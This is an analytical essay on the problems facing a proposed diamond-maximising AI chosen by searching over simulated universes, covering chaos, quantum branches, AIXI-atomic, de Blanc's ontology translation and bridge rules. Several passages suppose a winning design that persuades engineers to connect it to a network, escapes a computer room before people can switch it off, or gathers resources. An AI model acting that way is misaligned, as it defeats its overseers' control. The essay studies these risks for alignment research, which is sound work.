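The survivors would agree about the Earth's orbit for a long time, though they would soon disagree about its weather. But even large, slow systems can have uncertain futures when a measurement isn't precise enough. In *The Fate of the Milky Way-Andromeda System*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 starting states for our galaxy, Andromeda and two smaller galaxies, all consistent with present measurements, and ran each one forward for up to 10 billion years. The Milky Way and Andromeda merged in 90% of the runs, but this figure ranged from 64.7% to 100% depending on which value they chose for Andromeda's sideways motion within its measurement uncertainty.

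### What quantum mechanics changes

The proposal assumes that each candidate universe has a single future. In standard quantum mechanics, the state of the universe gives probabilities for many futures, often called branches. This can matter because chaos can amplify quantum effects beyond the scale of atoms.

The initial error in the billiards example is the smallest that quantum mechanics allows, so after about eight collisions, even a complete description of the table would not be enough to predict which ball gets hit. For molecules of air or water, Albrecht and Phillips find that quantum uncertainty makes the motion unpredictable in less than one collision. They also trace the randomness of a coin toss to quantum effects, because random molecular motion makes the timing of nerve signals vary by about a millisecond, which is enough to change the coin's rotation by about half a turn. They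 call this a plausibility argument and admit that their model of the toss leaves things out. They also claim, much more broadly, that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin, but the diamond search has a problem if even some large-scale events have one.

If so, a starting state no longer simply passes or fails the boundary conditions, because it reproduces the sensor readings in some of its branches and not in others. The filter would have to keep or discard branches instead. The design search would then have to average over the futures that remain. If $F_b(v,d)$ is the future in branch $b$ of universe $v$ with design $d$, and $p_b$ is its probability given the past readings, the score becomes:

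$$\sigma_Q(v,d) = \sum_b p_b \, \sigma\big(F_b(v,d)\big)$$

This can change which design wins. Suppose a design relies on a stored list of guesses about ten future quantum events, each with two equally likely outcomes. It makes 200 tonnes of diamond if every guess is right and none otherwise. A more careful design always makes 100 tonnes. In a simulator with a single future, each event has one fixed outcome. The search tries every possible memory, including all 1,024 lists, so the guessing design with the matching list wins with 200 tonnes. If scores are averaged over all the branches instead, each guessing design scores only $200/1{,}024$, or about 0.2 tonnes, and the careful design wins.

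The new score, $\sigma_Q$, ranks the designs the same way whether only one branch becomes real or all of them do, so using it doesn't require settling what branches are. It is the expected amount of diamond if only one becomes real, and the branch-weighted amount of diamond on the many-worlds interpretation, in which they all do.

Quantum uncertainty also makes the huge number of survivors less worrying. If the exact positions of air molecules stop being useful after one collision, the designers lose little by not knowing them. They need a representative sample of possible futures, which the survivors can provide if they are weighted correctly. The proposal weights them equally, which is the standard assumption in statistical mechanics for states that fit the same description. The designers therefore don't need to single out one universe, provided that the design that does best on average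 across the survivors also works in the real one.

### The argument from compression and generality

The author's main defence is that the best design won't depend on the details the model gets wrong. The supercomputer is smaller than the Earth, but it has to turn matter spread over billions of light years into diamond. It cannot store the position and velocity of every distant molecule, so the design must use a compact, general method and work out what to do when it reaches each place. Such a method depends on a few broad facts about physics, diamonds and the Earth, which the simulator probably has right. Testing designs in altered copies further favours those that don't rely on the details. The author concludes that the simulator only has to reach a certain level of accuracy, beyond which improvements would barely help and might do harm.

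The claim about storage is correct. A memory of $10^{18}$ bits, about 125 petabytes, could hold only about one part in $10^{64}$ of the $10^{82}$ bits needed for the gas and stars. But it could still hold billions of specific facts, and a few facts can be decisive if they concern the right time and place. The design is weakest just after the box opens, when it has no equipment of its own and people can still switch it off. A general agent with a memorised opening, such as exactly what to tell the first engineer who walks in, could beat the same agent without one. The author similarly concedes that, with a perfectly accurate model, a partly scripted setup would quite likely make more diamond than a general intelligence.

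So the size of the box isn't enough to rule out memorised details, and most of them have to be ruled out by averaging over universes. Because of chaos, the surviving universes soon differ in their weather and in who walks into the room and when, so a script that depends on such things fails in most of them. Averaging doesn't penalise a design for relying on something that is the same in every surviving universe. This does no harm if the shared fact is true, but nothing in the search distinguishes a true fact from a mistake that all the surviving universes share.

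Working in many universes is also weaker evidence of being a general agent than it seems. Mould grows in many kinds of houses without understanding any of them, and a simple self-copying machine that turns any carbon it meets into diamond might do well in many universes too. A general agent should beat the machine by finding carbon that the machine can't reach and defending the diamond it has made, so a general agent will probably win if one fits in the memory. But it would win mainly because it makes more diamond, not because of the need for compression.

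The author also expects that a search counting only the diamond in the nearer half of the observable universe would choose almost the same design, because even half is far too much territory to plan for in advance. This is plausible, and it suggests that the design wouldn't depend on where distant matter lies. But it doesn't show that the design could cope with errors in the physics, because both searches use the same physics.

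Whether a general agent needs only roughly correct physics depends on what it has to do first. It could learn which way Andromeda is moving by watching it for a few million years. But it first has to get out of a computer room on Earth, which requires knowledge of human languages, software and people. Sensor readings of gases and light wouldn't determine these details, but the designers could add whole libraries and copies of common software to the boundary conditions, well within the $10^{50}$-bit limit. Among universes that began hot and smooth, most of those with the right books on the right shelves presumably contain people who wrote them. The remaining candidates could therefore be alike in most of what an AI needs to know about human civilisation, even though they differ in nearly everything else.

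People's reactions are harder to model accurately. The search may select a design because it persuades simulated engineers to connect it to a network, but those engineers are only as realistic as the approximate chemistry of their brains. If real engineers would refuse, the design would never be connected, even if the model is accurate enough to predict the movements of galaxies.

### Do random changes resemble real errors?

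The altered copies of each surviving universe are supposed to protect against such mistakes. Chaos turns each small random change into different weather and accidents, so the copies test whether a design can cope with bad luck.

But many errors in a real model would affect every molecule in the same way. If the simulator's rules make diamond form too easily, it will form too easily in every copy, because changing a molecule's state doesn't change the rules it obeys. Random changes can also fail to correct an error in the state. If the model makes the air in a room slightly too warm, they would have to slow down a large share of roughly $10^{27}$ molecules to correct it. Copies with that many changes have almost no weight if the weights keep the typical number of changes near one.

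Predictions about Andromeda changed because of a shared error of this kind. *Apocalypse When?* (2024) had sampled the uncertainties in the galaxies' positions, motions and masses, and put the chance of no merger within 10 billion years at close to 50%. Measurements of Andromeda's motion from its blue and red stars disagreed by more than 200 kilometres per second, and Wu and colleagues had earlier traced the disagreement to a systematic offset in Gaia satellite data. After correcting for the offset and updating some other inputs, they used almost the same method as the 2024 paper and arrived at their 90% chance of a merger. Random sampling around the uncorrected motion could not have revealed the offset.

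If the surviving world-models are weighted correctly, a further true observation cannot lower the expected amount of diamond that the best design makes, because the designers could always ignore it. The claim that too much accuracy might do harm is therefore also wrong if the accuracy is real. In the toy universe of ten cells, a seventh sensor favoured the scripted design, which also had the higher expected score. Only false precision does harm, because the search then rewards designs for exploiting details that the real universe doesn't have.

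A better safeguard would be to vary the simulator's rules as well as its starting states, for example by making diamond harder to form everywhere, or by using several simulators that rely on different approximations. A design would then have to cope with errors that affect the whole universe. The designers would still have to decide which rules to vary and by how much, and they could include only errors they had thought of.

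## What happens if the true physics is not among the candidates?

A search over world-models can only return a model that its designers allowed it to consider. If every candidate universe obeys the wrong laws, more data and computation will only help the search find the best of the wrong candidates. Yudkowsky's example of this on Arbital is an agent called AIXI-atomic, whose programmers know about atoms but haven't discovered that atoms have parts.

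### AIXI-atomic

AIXI-atomic avoids AIXI's unreadable hypotheses by considering only universes made of classical atoms, all described in the same format. Each atom is a record that starts with a number for its type (carbon is type 6) and then lists the atoms bonded to it. A short function can therefore count diamond in every hypothesis the agent can consider by looking for type-6 records that list exactly four other type-6 records.

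The thought experiment needs two additions. First, the physics of 1900 gets some ordinary facts wrong, such as predicting that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, so the programmers add ad hoc rules that reproduce everything they have observed so far. Second, they have to tell the agent where it is, so every hypothesis contains one hypercomputer and a bridge rule, which specifies which part of a modelled universe produces the agent's sensor readings. Here the rule converts simulated light that strikes a webcam into webcam data.

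Otherwise the agent works like AIXI with a new goal. It starts with prior probabilities that favour simple atomic universes, updates them on the webcam data, and picks the action $a^*$ that leads to the most expected diamond:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid \text{data})\, D(h,a)$$

Here $D(h,a)$ is the expected amount of diamond in universe $h$ over some finite period if the agent takes action $a$ now and chooses the same way later.

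In a universe of indivisible atoms, AIXI-atomic would be a diamond maximiser. In ours, the agent eventually sees things that indivisible atoms don't easily explain, such as one element turning into another. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons. AIXI-atomic can't, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus, so it has to explain the results with atoms alone.

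The agent could keep a plain atomic world and treat each odd result as a coincidence. Or it could suppose that an atomic universe contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and uses the results to control what the webcam shows. This second hypothesis predicts the experimental results, though it sounds silly.

Some invented numbers show why the world with the computer ends up with more weight. The plain atomic world takes 100 bits to describe, and the world with the computer takes 300, because the description has to include the computer and its program. Each hypothesis's total also includes bits for data it predicts badly. An observed result that it gave a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Suppose every experiment adds 10 bits to the plain world's total and 1 bit to the computer world's. As in AIXI, a hypothesis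 with a total of $c$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-c}$.

| Experiments | Plain atomic world | World with the computer | Favoured hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 bits | 300 bits | Plain, by $2^{200}$ |
| 22 | 100 + 220 = 320 | 300 + 22 = 322 | Plain, by 4 |
| 23 | 100 + 230 = 330 | 300 + 23 = 323 | Computer, by 128 |
| 50 | 100 + 500 = 600 | 300 + 50 = 350 | Computer, by $2^{250}$ |

After 50 experiments, the agent favours the giant computer by a factor of about $10^{75}$. A direct description of a quantum universe might take only 200 bits and fit the data equally well. It would then be favoured over the computer by a factor of $2^{100}$, but AIXI-atomic cannot consider it.

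The argument assumes that some of the allowed universes are large and long-lived enough to hold such a computer. If the programmers set the limits too tightly for that, the agent would be left with the coincidences and would predict badly.

### Diamonds outside the simulation

If the favoured hypothesis were true, our world would be a pattern in the computer's memory. The records for the atoms in that memory describe the computer's hardware, so the function that counts diamonds counts none on Earth, only those in the outer universe, where the computer is. AIXI-atomic therefore tries to maximise the amount of diamond there.

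According to Arbital, it's not obvious what behaviour this would lead to. The agent might try to influence whoever built the computer, or to affect the hardware by making it run particular calculations. Turning our planet's carbon into diamond would help only by accident. The agent wouldn't necessarily be inactive, even with so few ways to affect the outer universe. It picks the action with the highest expected score, however small the margin, and gathering resources could easily look like the best way to gain a little influence there.

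Another way to describe the failure is that AIXI-atomic cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. In the formula, a universe has no effect on the agent's choice if its probability is zero or if $D$ is the same there for every action. An agent that believes in quarks but sees no value in anything made of them therefore behaves exactly like one that can't believe in quarks.

Adding the true physics to the candidates doesn't help unless the agent's goal also applies to it. Suppose the programmers add quantum universes to the hypotheses but keep the old counting function, which returns 0 for all of them. The agent becomes 99.9999% sure that it lives in a quantum universe. Action A would fill the galaxy with real diamond. Action B would do nothing in a quantum universe, but would create one extra diamond-bonded atom if the universe is atomic. A has an expected score of 0 and B has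 an expected score of 0.000001, so the agent chooses B.

Programmers today would start from quantum physics and avoid this particular mistake. But as Arbital points out, people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something more fundamental may underlie them. It recommends looking for a design that doesn't need the programmers to know the final ontology or, failing that, clearly marking their physics as an assumption that the AI's safety depends on.

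### Wrong laws in the diamond search

The diamond search also fixes its physical laws in advance, since every candidate universe runs on the physicists' simulator. But it has no simplicity prior, and its boundary conditions describe both the world and the sensor data. Universes where people exist only inside an atomic computer would fail the condition that requires billions of approximate humans on Earth.

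The best outcome under wrong laws would be no survivors, because the designers would then know something was wrong. They can't count on this, because even a record of $10^{50}$ bits leaves nearly all of the $10^{82}$ bits of uncertainty about gas and stars. Suppose the wrong laws make each true reading so unlikely that only one candidate in a thousand reproduces it by luck. Each reading then removes about 10 bits of uncertainty instead of 1, for a total of $10^{51}$, which is still a tiny fraction of $10^{82}$. The search finds no survivors only if the laws forbid a reading outright, or if the model is too coarse to have many states.

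Even if the simulator's laws are wrong, some candidates may well survive because they match the past readings by coincidence. Suppose the laws leave out radioactive decay, and one of the real sensors is a radiation counter next to a lump of uranium. A candidate then survives only if fast particles from space happen to hit its simulated counter at every moment when the real one clicked. Such universes are extremely rare, but the search considers enough starting states to find them. The filter selects for these coincidences only up to the last reading, so in the surviving candidates the extra clicks stop after that. The design search then picks the best AI for a world without radioactivity.

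The designers could catch this kind of error by filtering the candidates with the first half of the readings and checking whether the survivors predict the second half. Chaos would spoil many exact predictions, but not predictions of the average number of clicks per hour. This check only works for physics that affects the sensors, though. If something happens only at energies that no instrument has recorded, every candidate could omit it and still pass.

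The proposal relies on the physicists to revise the laws whenever the search fails. The simulator contains only the physics they put into it, but it can show them exactly what any set of laws implies. They could also have the unlimited computer generate new theoretical frameworks and use a modest AI to pick out the interesting ones. The claim is only that people with such a tool could model events accurately down to the scale of molecules and atoms, not that they would complete physics. On this view, the simulation could work around the occasional local phenomenon that nobody can explain.

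This is a good answer for known anomalies. The physicists could add radioactive decay as a measured rate without understanding its cause, which is how the simulator already treats molecular vibration. Working out what a theory predicts is also a bottleneck in physics, and unlimited computation would remove it. But the computer can't supply evidence from experiments that nobody has done. The physicists would have to stop at some point and start the design search with whatever laws they had.

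### The price of freezing physics

From then on, the simulator's physics is fixed. Suppose some undiscovered process could turn ordinary matter into carbon very efficiently. The search would reject any design that relied on it, because the process doesn't exist in the simulator and the design would fail there. The author accepts this limitation and gives another example, an unknown way of packing diamond more compactly.

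The search also penalises designs that run experiments to look for the process. In the table below, X relies on the process from the start, Y uses only known methods, and Z spends 5% of its resources on experiments and switches to the process if they reveal it.

| Design | Tonnes of diamond in the simulator | Tonnes in reality, if the process exists |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1,000 |
| Y | 100 | 100 |
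| Z | 95 | 950 |

The search builds Y, although Z would do more than nine times as well in the real universe. Research into fundamental physics never helps in the simulator, because there is nothing to discover beyond the rules that the physicists wrote. A winner might still be able to do such research if the ability came with a general talent for learning, which it would need anyway to find its way around an unfamiliar galaxy. But the ability to do this research would not raise its score, and any resources it used on the research would lower the score.

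Y would still make a lot of diamond, and the author suggests that known physics may turn out to be the best physics for making diamond. But the original problem asks for about as much diamond as any agent physically could make. Yudkowsky also describes a maximiser that must work well in a universe with "any number of possible physical laws". The author concedes that it's unclear whether an AI with fixed physics counts as a general intelligence.

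Varying the simulator's rules could help here too, if some of the variants included speculative physics. If a fraction $p$ of the weight in the average went to universes where the cheap process exists, Z would score $95 + 855p$ and beat Y once $p$ passed about 0.6%. But the designers would need a diamond score for every new set of laws, including any without carbon atoms as such, so they would have to decide what the goal refers to in each one.

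### Translating a goal between models

Rebinding means redefining the terms of a goal so that it still applies after the ontology changes. For AIXI-atomic, it would mean replacing "type-6 object" with "nucleus with six protons" and "bond" with "shared electrons". In the diamond search, the physicists rebind the goal themselves by rewriting the diamond score whenever they revise the laws. They can do this as long as they understand the new model. Models whose internal format nobody knows are a harder case. An agent that keeps discovering physics after launch would need a rule for rebinding its goal without the physicists.

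*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed a formula for this for a simple class of models, so the later statement on Arbital's page that there are no candidate formulas is slightly too strong. The formula matches each state of the new model with the states of the old model that behave most like it, then gives the new state their value.

The models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent chooses an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. Both the move and the reading can involve chance. Matrices describe all of this, with each column giving the probabilities that follow from one state:

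- $T_0^x$ gives the next state in the old model after action $x$, and $T_1^x$ does the same for the new model.
- $A_0$ and $A_1$ give the sensor reading for each state in the old and new models.
- $\phi$ translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states.
- $\psi$ translates each old state into a distribution over new states. De Blanc writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be an exact inverse.

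If the old goal gives state $i$ a utility of $U_0(i)$, the translated goal gives new state $j$ the average utility of its matches:

$$U_1(j) = \sum_i U_0(i)\, \phi_{ij}$$

To find good maps, de Blanc requires that each model can stand in for the other. Starting from a new state, one should be able to translate it into the old model, take an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and the sensor readings should agree too. The method chooses $\phi$ and $\psi$ to minimise the total mismatch:

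$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

$D(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over the columns. For one column it is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the two distributions match and infinite when $Q$ rules out something that $P$ allows. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which would make the matrices the wrong size to multiply. The version above follows his description in words.)

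### The corridor

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The obvious translation of the goal is still to stand at the right end, though there is a weak case for the fourth cell, where the agent used to think the end was.

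A hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements, found several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this $\phi$:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

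The two ends match exactly, and the new middle cell is split almost evenly between the old second and third cells. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent should stand at the right end. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, which also looks sensible.

The sensors force end cells to map to end cells. If $\phi$ sent new cell 5 to old cell 3, the old model would predict "neither end" where the new one predicts "right end", and the mismatch would be infinite. The middle cells can only be matched approximately. The other map, $\psi$, sends old cell 2 mostly to new cell 2 (0.715), partly to new cell 3 (0.270) and very slightly to new cell 1 (0.014). In the old model, stepping left from cell 2 always leads to cell 1. The same step by way of the new model leads there with probability only 0.715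 + 0.014 = 0.729, which adds about 0.46 bits to the total mismatch.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is accurate for the two middle cells of the old model, which each return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85, but it overstates the recovery of the new cells. New cell 3 comes back as itself only 28% of the time, and more often as cell 2 or cell 4. Some loss is unavoidable because five new cells are translated into only four old ones.

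He acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, covers only this class of models, and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and large models with internal structure. Unlimited computing power would remove the computational limit, and the diamond search already assumes that a simulated universe has finitely many states, so in principle the method could apply to a whole universe. It still could not handle a theory with continuous fields unless the programmers cut the theory into finite steps.

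The method also matches states by how they behave, regardless of what they are called. Suppose both models contain a hidden switch that stays on or off forever and affects nothing else, and the agent's goal is for it to be on. Matching "on" with "on" gives zero mismatch, but so does matching "on" with "off", so the translated goal could be the opposite of the original. This case won't arise with diamonds, because they do affect the world. But the method can only preserve distinctions that affect what the agent can do or see, and somebody still has to decide how much each distinction matters.

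### Carbon-14

Isotopes raise that question for diamonds. About 99% of natural carbon is carbon-12, which has six neutrons, and nearly all the rest is carbon-13. A trace is carbon-14, which has eight neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds but is heavier and radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The University of Bristol's *Scientists and engineers produce world's first carbon-14 diamond battery* (2024) announced a device powered by the radiation from a thin film of carbon-14 diamond, enclosed in carbon-12 diamond for safety.

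Yudkowsky's definition of carbon allows any number of neutrons, so it counts the film. But AIXI-atomic's programmers had never heard of neutrons, and the goal they gave it, to maximise type-6 objects bonded to four others, fits both "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons". These two rules would lead to different behaviour. An agent that counted only carbon-12 would find that about 5% of the atoms in a natural diamond don't qualify, because the atom or one of its four neighbours is the wrong isotope, so it would have a reason to take apart every diamond on Earth and sort the atoms.

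Even an agent that counted carbon-14 would avoid building with it, because the score depends on how long the bonds last. After 5,700 years, only about 1 atom in 32 would still be carbon with four carbon neighbours. But the decay rate doesn't determine whether the film counts as diamond while it lasts.

De Blanc's method would give an answer that depends on the agent's instruments, so whoever chose them would unintentionally decide what counts as diamond. Carbon-14 would match the old model's carbon if the instruments tested only chemical behaviour, but it would match nitrogen, which has almost the same mass, if they only weighed atoms.

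Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of whether we should care about it a lot. Someone who had met only humans and rocks would never have had to decide. Chimpanzees have some parts of a human mind and lack others, so we can know every fact about their brains and still have to choose. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a similar puzzle about any automatic method that learns from human answers to purely factual questions. If the method's translation depends on our values, it is unclear where it got the information about them. One reply in the discussion is that the information comes from assuming there is a true boundary to find, but there may not be one for carbon-14.

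It may be possible to separate the choice from the rest of the problem. Arbital suggests first finding a rule that would rebind "carbon" correctly if carbon-12 were the only isotope, then identifying the doubtful cases and asking about them. For diamonds, an agent could build only with carbon-12 and lose about 1% of the available carbon. Excluding the doubtful cases would be a more serious loss if the goal concerned people.

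### Asking the programmers

The obvious way to settle a doubtful case is for the AI to ask its programmers. Arbital recommends this over having the AI divide its efforts among all the possible meanings as if one of them were secretly correct, especially when those meanings call for different strategies.

To ask its programmers, the AI also needs a definition of "programmer". If that definition says that programmers are made of indivisible carbon atoms, discovering quantum fields leaves the AI with no programmers to ask, so the safeguard fails at the same time as the goal it was supposed to repair. Defining programmers through the sensors, as whoever appears on a particular webcam, avoids mentioning atoms, but the AI might then accept anything that appears on that webcam. A broader definition that would still work if the webcam changed has to pick out people in the AI's world-model, which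 brings back the original problem.

A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that the regress would ever start. An AI would presumably learn what a programmer is from experience, so it could relearn the concept the same way under the new physics. More likely, its beliefs about programmers would adjust along with its other beliefs. Six months later, the commenter still considered this a serious objection and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised it.

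The objection seems right for an AI that learns its concepts. People didn't lose track of their colleagues when they learned about quarks. But it doesn't apply to AIXI-atomic, whose programmers wrote its concepts directly into its format. If an AI can relearn "programmer", it can presumably relearn "diamond" too, so it would need to ask only about cases like carbon-14, where the old concept gives no answer. The commenter draws roughly this conclusion and regards the difficulty as an artefact of choosing a goal so simple that people are tempted to write it in by hand. How well concepts survive a change of theory depends on how the AI represents them.

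In the diamond search, the physicists can decide whether carbon-14 counts before the design search begins, but the winning design may not consult them afterwards. The search selects it for its behaviour under the simulator's laws, where it never encounters new physics. Suppose two designs behave identically in every simulated universe. If they discovered that the real laws are different, one would keep making diamond from six-proton nuclei, while the other would lose interest in our universe, as AIXI-atomic does. Both have the same diamond score, so the score gives no basis for choosing the one that would keep making diamond.

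## What happens if every computable universe is a candidate?

The simplest way to avoid excluding the true physics is to search over every universe that a computer program can generate. The real universe is then among the candidates, provided that its laws are computable, and the diamond proposal assumes that they are, or nearly so. AIXI already searches this widely, so it could believe in the quantum universe that AIXI-atomic was unable to consider.

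If every computable universe is a candidate, nobody knows how to count the diamonds, because arbitrary programs don't share a format the way AIXI-atomic's hypotheses did. One program might store each carbon atom as a separate record. Another might represent the same atom as a pattern in a field, spread across its whole memory, and a third might calculate the webcam's picture with a shortcut that involves no atoms.

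Yudkowsky notes that a diamond maximiser built for any number of possible physical laws also faces "naturalized induction", the problem of reasoning about universes that physically contain the reasoner. But the trouble with counting diamonds already appears in programs a few lines long.

### Two programs that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose that at each step an agent either presses a button or leaves it alone, and then receives one bit from a sensor. Here are two programs that predict the bit:

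- Program A stores one bit, $x$, which starts at 0. Pressing the button flips $x$. The output is $x$.
- Program B stores two bits, $u$ and $v$, which both start at 0. At every step it flips $v$, and it also flips $u$ if the agent leaves the button alone. The output is 1 if $u$ and $v$ differ, and 0 if they match.

| Step | Button | $x$ in A | $u$, $v$ in B | Output of A | Output of B | Ones stored in A | Ones stored in B |
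|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Pressed | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Left alone | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Left alone | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Pressed | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Left alone | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The outputs of A and B are the same at the start and remain the same after every step. Pressing the button flips $x$ in A and only $v$ in B, so both outputs change. Not pressing it changes nothing in A and flips both bits in B, so neither output changes. So any test based only on outputs gives the same result for A and B, whatever the agent does and however long it watches.

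Suppose a programmer guesses that every stored 1 represents a diamond. If A describes the world, pressing the button on the first step produces one diamond and not pressing it produces none. If B does, pressing produces one and not pressing produces two. So the agent should press under A but not under B, and it cannot determine by experiment which program is right.

A simplicity prior favours A over the other program because A is shorter, and no observation will change the ratio of their weights. But believing A doesn't settle what $x$ means. A third program could start $x$ at 1, flip it in the same way and output the opposite of $x$. It makes the same predictions and is about as short as A, but if 1 still stands for diamond, the first press destroys one. The idea that 1 stands for diamond came from the programmer, and nothing in the sensor data supports it.

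### Utility functions over histories

Wyeth and Hutter's generalised AIXI, which maximises a utility function $u$ over histories, doesn't solve this problem. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\nu w_\nu \, \mathbb{E}_{\nu}^{\pi}[u]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $\nu$ is a hypothesis about the environment, and $w_\nu$ is its weight under a simplicity prior. The last term is the average utility of the histories that would result if the agent followed $\pi$ in environment $\nu$.

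Programs A and B generate the same histories under every policy, so the last term is the same for both, whatever $u$ is. No utility function of this kind can make the agent press the button if A is true and not press it if B is true. The designer can build a guess about diamonds into $u$, but the guess has to be right for every program that could have produced the history.

Wyeth and Hutter also require $u$ to be continuous: for any margin, a long enough beginning of a history must determine its utility to within that margin. Otherwise there may be no best policy. In their example, the agent can collect a payoff once, and the payoff is $1 - 1/t$ if it acts at step $t$. Waiting one more step always gives a slightly higher payoff, but never acting gives zero. A diamond maximiser with no end date could have the same problem. If another year spent building factories always led to more diamond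 in the end, there would be no best time to switch to making diamond. A fixed end date or a discount on later diamond would avoid this.

Some of AIXI's hypotheses also stop making predictions after a while. One interpretation is that the agent dies, in which case $u$ needs a value for histories that end early. For example, an agent can take a reward of 1 or 2 at each step, but each attempt to take 2 has a 50% chance of ending its history before the reward arrives. If rewards at step $t$ are weighted by $2^{-t}$, always taking 1 is worth 1 and always taking 2 is worth $2/3$.

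It makes sense for a reward maximiser to count nothing after its death. But a diamond lasts after its maker stops receiving data, so a diamond maximiser would need $u$ to estimate how much diamond it leaves behind. Wyeth and Hutter prefer to treat the missing predictions as ignorance about what comes next. Under one rule they study, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation, though they don't think ignorance by itself justifies this pessimism.

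### A program that predicts by simulating forecasters

Yudkowsky gives an extreme example of a program whose contents bear little resemblance to what it predicts. The program simulates a large universe until a superintelligent civilisation evolves there. It then gives the civilisation the agent's past sensor readings and some motive to forecast the next ones, and outputs the forecasts.

To find out how much diamond our world contains, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe from the program's memory, locate the civilisation in it and work out how its members think. It would then have to find the concept of theirs that most resembles diamond, and would get an answer only if they had already estimated how much of it our world contains. If a cruder function searched the memory for carbon, any it found would be in the simulated universe, not in our world.

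This may seem too roundabout to get much weight. But AIXI's prior depends on the length of a program and takes no account of how long it runs. Laws that eventually produce a civilisation could be very short, although the program would also need instructions for finding the forecasters and passing them the data. (The forecasters might also have reasons to mislead the agent, which is a separate problem.)

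### Looking for the sensor record anywhere

The diamond proposal includes its own version of the wider search, in case physicists are fundamentally wrong about the laws. The designers would specify only the general mathematical structure they think any laws must have. The computer would then generate every universe of that kind, up to some enormous size and perhaps with a simplicity prior, and keep those that contain the sensor record somewhere. The author calls these "Tegmarkian universes", after the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who argues that every mathematical structure physically exists.

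The designers could no longer use approximate facts such as the number of people on Earth, because each mathematical framework would need its own translation of "people" and "Earth". A sensor reading would be just a bit, with no indication that it measured the frequency of light. The author therefore expects to need an enormous record, which conflicts with the need for reliable sensors. If each bit has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, a trillion-bit record has only about a 37% chance of being error-free, and a single error would rule out the real universe as a candidate.

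A bigger problem is that the sensor record only has to appear somewhere in the universe. A very simple universe could consist of a counter that writes 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in binary. If it runs long enough, it contains the real sensor record, along with every false one. It would therefore pass the test whatever the sensors recorded, and a simplicity prior would rank it far above any universe with atoms in it.

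A limit on the size of candidate universes helps only if it is tight. A universe with $10^{90}$ random bits probably contains no chance copy of a record much longer than 300 bits, since $2^{300}$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. But nobody knows how large our whole universe is, so a limit loose enough to be certain to include it may also admit universes so large or long-lived that random motion reproduces the record many times.

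Almost none of those chance copies would have an Earth around them. A bare copy of a trillion-bit record needs $10^{12}$ bits to come out right by luck, whereas a copy surrounded by an Earth needs something like $10^{50}$. Most would be isolated records in an otherwise disordered universe, and whatever came next would be noise. Physicists call the equivalent for observers a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance with false memories of a past. The author wants the search to discount these chance copies but doesn't give a rule for it.

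Some unwanted copies of the sensor record don't arise by chance. A universe that contains a computer simulating our sensors, like the one AIXI-atomic comes to believe in, also contains their record. Even in our own universe, the record exists on the sensors' hard drives and in every backup. To test a design, the simulator needs a location for the supercomputer, and the presence of the record somewhere in a universe doesn't determine that location.

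### What a bridge rule costs

The variant lacks a bridge rule like the one AIXI-atomic's programmers supplied. The search could add one to each candidate and include the rule's length in the candidate's total. Suppose a record has $10^{12}$ bits, 90% of which are predictable from the true physics. The counting universe takes 100 bits to describe, but pointing to the right place in it takes about $10^{12}$ more, as many as writing out the record. The real universe might take 1,000 bits for its laws, 10,000 for the bridge rule and $10^{11}$ for the unpredictable readings. These figures are invented, but the real universe would have a shorter total than the counting universe for any record that is long and predictable enough.

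In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021) argue that bridge rules have problems of their own. They expect a bridge rule to take more bits to specify than the laws of physics. A rule connecting sensor readings to a clump of dust in space also takes about as many bits as one connecting them to a computer, so the agent starts out thinking it is about as likely to be the dust as the computer.

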